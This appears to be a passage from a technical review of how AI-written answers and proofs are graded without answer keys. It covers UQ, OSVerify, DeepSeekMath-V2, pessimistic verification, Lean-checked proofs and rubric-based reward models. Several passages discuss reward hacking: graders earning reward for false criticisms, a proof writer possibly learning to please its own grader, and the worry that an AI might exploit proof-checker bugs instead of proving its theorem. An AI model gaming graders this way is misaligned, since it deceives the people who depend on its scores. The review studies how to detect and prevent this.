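The paper's claim that grading skill transfers rests on 30 further Stack Exchange questions that met the same criteria as the 500 but had known answers. The graders were about as accurate on these as on Humanity's Last Exam, which Nie and colleagues describe as "meaningful transfer". With only 30 answers, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The researchers had also used these questions to help design the graders, so the questions were not a fresh test. Because the questions had already been answered, the result shows at most that skill carries over from one test with a hidden answer key to another.

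In a separate check, people judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions and agreed with the grader on 98 of the 100 verdicts. But only one of the 100 answers was right, so a grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with people on 99. The grader passed three answers, including the right one.

### The unsolved questions since 2025

*UQ* also has a public website where anyone can submit or review answers. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page lists ten questions as solved by models, the same number the paper reports. The newest model from a major company on UQ's leaderboard is GPT-5, which the paper did not test. The grader passed 88 of GPT-5's 500 answers, more than for any other model, but none counts as confirmed.

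This probably reflects a shortage of reviewers more than a lack of right answers. The grader cut the experts' work from thousands of answers to a few hundred, as intended, but even that seems to have been too many for volunteers to check across dozens of specialist subjects. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 500 questions today's much stronger models could answer.

The surrogates are also out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 61.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page. If 61.4% of the surrogate answers were right and the three-stage grader's t and f stayed the same, its precision would be 83% instead of 31%. A developer could think the grader had improved when only the answers had. Surrogates for unsolved questions need to be ones that current models mostly get wrong, so developers need to replace them regularly.

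Larger searches for solutions have faced the same shortage of reviewers. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) had a system of language models extract about 3,800 open problems from research papers and try to solve them. Screening flagged 485 results as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 (44%) are solutions, though these estimates rely partly on language models. The most reliable figures come from 420 problems in papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Screening flagged 41 results, and the papers' authors confirmed four, in two cases after reading only the main idea. That is about 10%, close to *UQ*'s 11%, but it is a minimum because the researchers report only results they had checked carefully. They did not systematically review the results that screening rejected, so the number of solutions it missed is unknown.

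An "open" label can also be out of date. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used a model to screen attempts at 700 problems marked open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and experts evaluated the attempts that remained. They counted 13 problems as addressed, but for eight of these the model had found a solution already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. A grader that can find an overlooked published solution can use it as an answer key. Where a conjecture can be stated formally, researchers can avoid the need for a grader by requiring a proof that a computer can check, as *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does for 68 open problems.

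### Newer graders for questions without a key

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a solution by showing it to a model as a worked example and measuring how often the model then solves closely related questions whose answers are known. One question asks for a number connected with a symmetry group called D₈. The right answer is 11,504, but one wrong solution counts the wrong kind of object and gets 170. A model that copies this method for a related group, E₇, will probably make the same mistake, which the researchers can detect because they know the answer for E₇.

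The test of this method used research-level mathematics questions with nine model-written solutions each, four right and five wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reached an AUC of 0.80 with the new method, compared with 0.71 when it judged the solutions directly with the same number of runs. The advantage was largest on questions the model could almost never solve, where direct judging was much worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones. Direct judging did better on easier contest problems, because the model could solve the related questions whatever example it was given.

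This is closer to what grading unsolved questions requires, but it still depends on an answer key for neighbouring questions, if not for the question itself. Only some open problems have solved neighbours that call for the same method, and the lack of them is part of why the others are open. Son and colleagues leave tests on open problems to future work.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to *UQ* and has the same first author. *UQ*'s strictest grader rejected three-quarters of the right answers, a heavy loss if each one might be a discovery. The new system, OSVerify, reverses *UQ*'s priority. It aims to reject no more than a small share of right solutions, such as 5%, and as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

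OSVerify splits grading between two models. The first proposes possible errors, looking at the whole solution and then at smaller and smaller pieces. The second decides whether each proposed error is real and, if so, serious enough to invalidate the solution. The reasoning is that confirming a specific objection should be easier than finding one.

The second model can also learn from an answer key. To make training examples, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the model the reference answer and had it judge each proposed error in a wrong solution five times. They labelled an error serious if the copy judged it so at least three times, and discarded the other proposed errors. They labelled all objections to right solutions unfounded. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reproduce these labels. In the tests, it judged proposed errors without reference answers. The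 method is similar to SCRIT's, except that this model learns to judge a proposed criticism instead of writing its own.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the right ones. "Voting" means judging the whole solution many times and counting the votes.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify, untrained | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
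| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Splitting the job helped on all three sets. Training with the key added 19 points on Putnam100, a set of competition problems, but nothing on H2V. It added only about 4 points on FirstProof-Eval, whose research-level problems were not in the training data. So some of what the model learned from the key carried over to harder problems, but most of the gain there came from splitting the job, which needs no key.

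Suppose that 1% of the solutions to a set of research problems are right and that the rates for FirstProof-Eval hold. Experts would then have to read about 68 solutions for each right one they found if voting were the grader, compared with about 40 if the trained version of OSVerify were.

Nie, Ye and colleagues also used OSVerify on open problems. With a system that writes proofs, it helped settle three conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics, and experts have confirmed the proofs. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. These results show that a grader can contribute to unsolved questions, but they don't establish its error rate, which would require knowing how many wrong proofs it passed and how many right ones it rejected.

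The 5% limit is also hard to guarantee outside a test. OSVerify rejects a solution when its score for the most serious error crosses a threshold, and choosing that threshold requires solutions already known to be right. For an open problem, those solutions have to come from similar problems that have been solved. In *UQ*, a grader passed 14% of answers to surrogate questions but only 5% of answers to unsolved ones, though both sets of answers came mostly from the same models. If OSVerify became stricter in the same way, it could reject far more than 5% of the right solutions, and nobody would notice unless experts also read some of the rejected solutions.

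## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof grader trained on expert scores, not reference solutions

The trained version of OSVerify learned from labels produced by a model that could see reference answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a proof grader without reference solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the grader learned to predict the scores. People can find faults in a proof without a correct one to compare it with, as they must when a problem is unsolved, and the researchers believed a model could learn to do the same.

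### Learning from scores

The training data came from 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests. A language model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and error-prone. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs under one general rubric: 1 for a complete proof with every step justified, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. This rubric can be written without solving any of the problems, unlike an olympiad mark scheme, which usually lists the steps that earn marks on one particular problem.

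The grader sees the problem, the proof and the rubric. It describes any faults it finds and then gives a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the grader's, the reward during training is

1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns half the reward, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

Because the reward depends only on the score, a grader can earn it with a wrong criticism. If the experts gave a proof 0 because its last step is wrong, a grader that blames the correct first step and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. Graders often reach right verdicts for bad reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' reasons with experts' analyses of 888 proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but only 55% for reasons that matched the experts' well enough.

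To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to judge the first one's criticisms, a step they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the first grader's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the second grader learned to predict these ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so criticizing a correct step earned nothing even when the score was right.

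The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader measured this quality, and the first grader had trained to get high ratings from it, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement. The second grader also guards only against invented faults. It is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the experts' scores discouraged the first grader from missing real faults.

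### Labelling new proofs without people

The grader's scores then served as rewards for a model learning to write proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, and an accurate self-assessment was worth 24% of the reward. A worthless proof could therefore earn 0.24 if the model graded it as worthless, but earned nothing if the model claimed it was complete.

A better proof writer makes subtler mistakes, which experts take longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore developed a way to label new proofs automatically:

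1. The grader writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. The second grader reads each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of these readings uphold it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to the experts.

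The paper gives no values for n, m and k, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2, with a proof for the sequence problem from the first section. The proof uses the weighted total correctly and arrives at 1347, but never shows that the sequence has a limit, so it deserves a score of 0.5.

Five of the eight analyses report no errors and score the proof 1. Two identify the missing step and score the proof 0.5. The eighth also gives 0.5, but because of a false claim that the weighted total changes as the window moves. The second grader confirms one of the analyses about the missing step in all five of its readings, the other in four, and the false objection in only one. Two analyses with the lowest score are therefore confirmed, so the label is 0.5. A majority vote of the eight analyses would have given 1.

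If just one analysis had identified the missing step, the proof would have been sent to the experts or discarded. If none had, the proof would have been labeled 1.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. The main risk is in the last case of the example, because a label of 1 means only that the grader found no fault that its partner would confirm. If the grader always misses a certain kind of error, proofs containing it enter the training set as good proofs, and the next version learns to accept them. Running more analyses helps only with errors that the grader sometimes detects.

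### Pessimistic verification

In the example, two confirmed objections outweighed five clean readings. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They reject a proof as soon as one reading reports a fault, without having a second grader confirm it.

This can work better than voting. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof, independently of the others. With nine readings, there is a 96% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 10% chance that most of them do. A majority vote would therefore be worse than a single reading at catching the error. But the pessimistic rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each reading independently has a 5% chance of finding a fault in a correct proof, nine readings will reject 37% of correct proofs.

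The rule rejects fewer correct proofs if a second grader confirms the faults first. If that grader upheld 90% of the real faults and 20% of the invented ones, nine readings would still catch 94% of wrong proofs but reject only 9% of correct ones.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority voting made almost no difference, while pessimistic verification kept improving as they added readings. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first fault. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-marked solutions to olympiad-level problems. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, but the share of incorrect proofs it rejected rose from about 66% (the figure implied by the published F1 score) to 82%.

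The method also helped a model solve problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs using 12 readings of the whole text, and 22 when it revised them using the version that divides the proof, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens. These are single runs on six problems, so the order of the methods is more informative than the exact scores.

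### What the experts judged

For the hardest contests, DeepSeekMath-V2 started by generating 64 proofs of each problem and checking each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proof of each problem. On other tests, only DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs.

| Test | Outcome | Marked by |
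|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, 1 in part | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate contest) | 118 points out of 120 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal model on the easier half, but not on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five topics | Its own grader |
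| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024 | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Its own grader |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The last two results are much weaker evidence, because the proof writer had trained for high scores from the same line of graders. If it had learned to write in a way that raises this grader's scores, it would have had an advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini unrelated to mathematics.

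In the expert-marked contests, the model's checks were a good guide to which of its proofs were right. It fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the first three rows, and its proofs of these passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

### Are expert scores an answer key?

Shao and colleagues' grader was trained without reference solutions, but it did learn from expert scores, at least until automatic labels replaced them. For grading, those scores are an answer key. Unlike SCRIT, DeepCritic and the proof graders from Mahdavi and colleagues also learned from human verdicts.

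Writing a reference solution requires solving the problem, but the solution can then help grade any number of attempts. An expert's score covers only one proof, but the expert only has to be able to check that proof. Experts could therefore score a proposed proof of an open problem that none of them could have solved. Their job was easier in this study because contest problems generally have known solutions.

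Expert scores can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human markers had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the markers had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of GPT-5's objections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B, a much weaker grader, 18 of 20 such objections were baseless. If DeepSeek's experts missed errors in the same way, its grader would have lost reward for finding them and could have learned to overlook them.

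The contest results are weak evidence of how well the grader would work on unsolved problems. The contest problems have answer keys, which were hidden from the grader, and are the same kind of problem it trained on. The model also solved most of them, so correct proofs were far more common than they would be for an open problem. The paper does not report how often the grader accepted wrong proofs in these contests.

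The rubric would also need to change, because it gives no credit for citing a published result unless the proof also proves that result. This makes sense in a contest, but most research papers build on theorems proved elsewhere, so a grader that applied the rule strictly would reject nearly all of them.

### Graders for more advanced mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench* is the closest test of the same approach on harder material. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The experts marked whether each proof was valid and where it went wrong, so training could reward the grader for matching their reasons. The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method in turn.

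| Grader | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More annotated proofs, mostly wrong | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| 1,200 repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained for this task | 63.2% | 80.0% |

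Adding repaired proofs to the training set made the biggest difference. The set had contained mostly flawed proofs, which made the grader too strict. Models used the experts' suggestions to fix some of these, which gave the grader more examples of proofs it should accept. The test had only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Training also included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the grader may have already seen some of the test problems.

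By the formula in the previous section, a pass from the final grader multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 5.3, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model. But if only one proof in a hundred were right, and the same rates held, a proof that passed would still have just a 5% chance of being right.

The study also bears on whether a grader has to be a good solver. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78). Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall grading skill, partly because some strong models were too harsh. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs in the main test, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault.

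The First Proof project provides research-level problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues had 30 experts referee 39 AI-written solutions to ten such problems, with two or three referees for each solution. The solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader that judges proofs by how careful they look could easily pass such a proof.

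*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on 16 of these solutions, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in a single reading. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them separately. About three-quarters of its objections were correct with either method.

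Repeated readings helped much less here than on contest problems. Pooling the faults from several readings raised the modular method's share of errors found from 66% to 71%, about one more error, and barely changed the ordinary method's. This suggests that the readings missed the same errors, whereas the 96% in the earlier example assumed that readings were independent. If so, a research proof that passes 64 checks may be little more likely to be correct than one that passes a few. Neither method used a trained grader, so training might still help, though it added little to OSVerify's results on research-level problems.

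*From Solvers to Research* reports that First Proof still relied on human referees for its third batch, in October 2026, and that a wrong proof could now receive a negative mark. Blank submissions scored zero, so a system could score higher by withholding a proof it recognised as wrong. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the best system solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five and solved three of the other five.

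### Proofs that a computer can check

The best-known proofs of open problems in 2026 were written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so they did not depend on a learned grader.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. They had established four things:

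- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

One of those checkers, nanoda, took less than half an hour to check the exported proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Nobody had to understand the argument first. A draft explanation in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

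The startup Physical Superintelligence also published a complete Lean version of the proof with *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), which concerns the limits of quantum computers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

For such problems, Lean serves as an answer key and is more reliable than any grader in this section. It can still go wrong if its kernel has a bug. AI systems found several such bugs in 2026, and more checkers were added in response, including one with a formal proof of its own consistency, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). People also worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen one do so unless somebody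 asked it to.

A more common difficulty is making sure that the code proves the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a, b and c can all be 0. An expert would spot this quickly. But a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, and an error in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

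Lean code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Proofs that Lean code doesn't fully cover still need human readers or learned graders, as does any work that nobody can state formally, such as an essay.

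## References used only in training, for open-ended tasks

Essays and advice have no single correct solution, so researchers have trained graders for them using a list of criteria, a record of which of two responses someone preferred, or a version written by an expert instead. As with SCRIT's correct solutions, the grader sees this material only during training.

### A rubric that only the teacher sees

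*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes STEP-GRM, a grader that chooses the better of two responses. It is a generative reward model, which means it writes out its reasoning before choosing. It lists criteria for the question, decides which response, if either, each criterion favours, and then names a winner. Its instructions use a cooking request as an example. The criterion that the response should give exact quantities for every ingredient favours the first response. The criterion that it should explain why each step is necessary favours neither.

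Like DeepSeek's proof grader, a grader rewarded only for its verdict can give bad reasons for it. Here it could pick winners by length or polish and then fill in the criteria to match. To prevent this, the researchers gave it two more sources of feedback. One is a hidden rubric, which guides the choice of criteria:

1. The grader reads the question and both responses and writes its evaluation without the rubric.
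2. A copy of the same model, with the rubric in view, rereads this evaluation. It writes nothing new. For each word, it works out how likely it would have been to write that word at that point.
3. A gate compares this probability, p⁺, with the grader's own probability, p, and gives the word a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Training makes the grader more likely to write the words with high weights.

The gate is

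g = 1 / (1 + e^(−5Δ)), where Δ = log p⁺ − log p.

A word's weight, g, is 0.97 if the rubric doubles the word's probability, 0.5 if the rubric makes no difference, and 0.03 if it halves the probability. The training loss is the average of g(log p⁺ − log p) over all the words, where p⁺ and p are a word's probabilities with and without the rubric. With p⁺ held fixed, lowering this loss raises p for every word in proportion to g. If every word had the same weight, these increases would cancel out on average, because reinforcing whatever the grader happens to write favours no word over another. The grader therefore learns from the rubric through the differences in weight.

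The other source of feedback is a small model, the probe, which checks the verdict on each criterion. It receives the question, the two responses and one criterion, but not the grader's final choice. The grader earns up to 1 point for agreeing with the probe, 1 point for the right winner and up to 0.2 for following the format. The hidden-rubric loss has a weight of 0.1.

### What the hidden rubric adds

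The training data came from about 109,000 pairs of responses in public datasets covering conversation, mathematics and code. The prompt for the copy describes the rubrics as expert-provided, but the only annotator the paper describes is Qwen3.5-397B, a language model about a hundred times the size of the smaller grader. The researchers kept Qwen's evaluation of a pair only if Qwen preferred the same response as the dataset.

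The hidden rubric also states which response each criterion favours, so the copy can almost work out the winner from it. This makes the rubric partly an answer key, as well as advice about what matters.

The researchers tested the grader on two benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs from conversation, safety and reasoning tasks. RM-Bench tests whether a grader values content over style, using inserted errors and differences in polish. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% across the two, while GPT-4o averaged 79.6% and the best older reward model in the comparison averaged 80.6%. The table shows what each part of the training contributed. The first two columns are for the 4-billion-parameter version, and the last three come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences.

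| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right winner | Criteria match people's | Right verdicts on criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the winner only | 83.5 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Full method without hidden rubric | 83.9 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Full method without probe | 83.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full method | 85.3 | 74.0 | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

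Rewarding the grader only for its choice of winner improved those choices but made its explanations worse, as the researchers had feared. Adding the hidden rubric raised scores by 1.4 points on RewardBench and 0.1 on RM-Bench, an average of about 0.8. That gain is small enough that chance could explain some of it. Without the gate, the rubric barely changed the average (79.0, compared with 78.9 without the rubric), as one would expect if ungated feedback cancels out.

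The hidden rubric made the largest difference to the criteria, raising their match with people's from 28.8 to 35.3. But another Qwen model turned the human comments into reference evaluations and measured the match. If a Qwen model also wrote the hidden rubrics, the grader may have learned to phrase criteria as Qwen models do, which would raise this score even if the grader were no better at identifying what people care about.

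This work is only partly open-ended, since the training data and both benchmarks include questions with right answers. The paper does not report how much the rubric contributes on each type of task. Even the 129 conversation questions in RM-Bench mainly test whether a grader notices an inserted error. STEP-GRM was also trained on preferences about conversation, so its results do not show that skill learned in mathematics carries over to conversation.

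*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses a reference answer, which is closer to an ordinary answer key. Its teacher copy is given the question and the reference answer, while the student learns to write a rubric from the question alone. This could help with open-ended questions if the student learns what a good answer needs, but a rubric based on one answer could also require that answer's particular choices.

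### Would another question's rubric do as well?

Improvement after training with a hidden reference does not prove that the reference caused it. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* tested this with models that solve mathematics problems. A copy of the model scored the student's attempts word by word, as in STEP-GRM. The researchers prepared six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. In two control conditions, the copy saw no reference or the answer to a different problem. These are the gains of Qwen3-1.7B on new problems after 100 training steps:

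| What the copy saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| The answer | 2.41 |
| The full reasoning | 2.38 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |

Training without any reference produced more than half of the largest gain. The student could still learn from the copy because the copy was set to reason at length, while the student answered directly during training. Using the polished solution as a reference made the gain 1.3 points larger than using no reference, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

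The reference mattered more for another model, SmolLM3-3B. Halfway through training, the version whose copy was given the full reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the version trained without a reference. By the end, both scored below the untrained model, though the version trained with the reference had dropped less.

A reference solution to a different problem can work better than the correct solution. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using a copy of the model as its teacher. When neither the student nor the teacher reasoned at length, the student's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% if the teacher had the correct solution, and to 67.6% if it had the solution to another problem. When the teacher did reason at length, the student averaged 59.4% if the teacher had the correct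 solution and 60.3% if it had none. The researchers trained each version only once, and the results varied with the training data and model size. For two smaller models trained on mathematics, giving the reasoning teacher the correct solution did help on several competition sets.

These experiments trained solvers, and SCRIT's results suggest that a reference may matter more for a grader. But running the same controls on STEP-GRM would show what it learned from its rubric.

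Leaving out the rubric is not enough. STEP-GRM's copy is the same model in the same mode, so with the same prompt and no rubric it would agree with the grader on every word. Every weight would be 0.5, and the grader would learn nothing from the copy. The published version without the hidden rubric is therefore close to a no-reference control, and it suggests that the rubric, or something that came with it, is worth about 0.8 points. The copy also received different instructions and was told which response each criterion favoured. Three more versions would separate these effects:

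- **The right rubric without its verdicts.** The copy sees the criteria but not which response each one favours. If the gain disappears, it came from the leaked verdicts.
- **A rubric from another question.** It has the same format and length, and its verdicts belong to the other pair of responses. If the gain remains, the grader did not need the right criteria.
- **The copy's instructions alone.** The copy receives its usual instructions with the rubric left blank. Any gain comes from the instructions.

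Everything else would have to stay the same, and each version would need several training runs because the differences are small. The tests should include pairs where people disagreed with the model that wrote the rubrics, since STEP-GRM's training data left out pairs where that model disagreed with the dataset.

If another question's rubric worked just as well, STEP-GRM would have learned how to organise an evaluation rather than what matters in a particular question. That would still be useful, because developers could train graders for open-ended work without writing a rubric for each question.

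### Turning open-ended prompts into multiple choice

Another approach turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that have a correct answer. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts for which a dataset listed a preferred and a rejected response. They showed a model each prompt with both responses in random order and asked which was better. A simple program gave a reward of 1 if the model picked the preferred response and 0 if it didn't.

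The program's check is exact, but the answer key consists of preferences from existing datasets. If the people or models that supplied those preferences tended to favour long or agreeable responses, the training would reward the grader for favouring them too.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model that writes the answers, not a separate grader. They hoped that practice choosing between responses would improve the model's reasoning when it wrote its own. Training on multiple choice alone made its responses very short, so they added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction-following. The middle column is for models trained only with the reward model.

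| Model | Before training | Reward model only | With multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models reason before they answer, and they gained much more from multiple choice than the third, which answers without reasoning. To test whether access to the preferences explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues trained the first model on the same pairs with DPO, a common method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. The DPO-trained model scored only 33.77, so having the model reason about which response was better seems to have mattered.

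On one creative-writing benchmark, the first model's score rose from 69.52 with the reward model alone to 75.65 with multiple choice, which is evidence that practice in judging can improve writing. However, the study did not measure whether the models became better judges, and such benchmarks often rely on AI graders, whose scores may reflect the same preferences used in training.

Expert work can supply the labels instead. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained one model in two roles. As a writer, it tried to produce answers that could pass for an expert's. As a critic, it saw an expert's answer and one of its own, unlabelled, and tried to identify the expert's. The critic's reward was 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. It could also declare a tie, for which the reward in one setting was 0.55, so choosing was worthwhile only when the critic was more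 than 55% sure.

GPT-5 preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's poems to the experts' poems in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative method. Cai and colleagues also used the critic without expert answers, in knockout tournaments between 16 of the model's own answers to a mathematics problem. This raised the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic had therefore learned to compare two answers even when neither came from an expert, although picking the most common answer might have worked as well. The corresponding test for open-ended work would be a tournament between poems, judged by people. That test matters because a critic could recognize expert poems by their style without being able to tell which of two unfamiliar poems is better.

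Labels can also come from deliberately damaging a response. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, edited responses so that each copy lacked one good property. Some copies left out required content, and others added unsupported claims or irrelevant material. The original counts as better by construction. The researchers used these pairs to choose between candidate graders, without training any model. They picked the grader that did best on its weakest type of damage, so that a high average could not mask poor performance on one type.

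SCRIT's experiment with planted faults showed that they are a limited guide to quality. Damaged copies also give no guidance on choosing between two undamaged essays that take different approaches. Xu and colleagues note that success on their pairs will carry over to real responses only if the damage is representative of the faults in those responses.

### One good answer is not an answer key

The hidden material in these studies is usually a rubric or a choice between two responses. There is good reason not to show the grader one model answer and treat departures from it as errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in 310 summaries of news articles, in which people had already marked 320 sentences as wrong and 312 as correct. They gave Gemini each summary alone, or with the original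 article, a good summary written by a person, or both.

| Shown beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The reference summary on its own did not help, though the small drop is within the noise. Adding it to the article did much more harm, more than doubling the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged.

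Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an article can have many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed a bridge and delayed a ferry, and the reference summary mentions only the bridge. A summary that mentions the ferry is just as accurate, but a judge looking for support in the reference will not find any. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference even when it also had the article because two short texts are easier to compare, though they did not test this directly.

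On questions with one right answer, the result was the opposite. The same judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 with only the question and the response. Part of that advantage arises because a correct response repeats the reference. Comparing the share of wrong answers caught is fairer, and the judge caught 88.2% with the reference answer and 85.0% with a passage containing the relevant facts.

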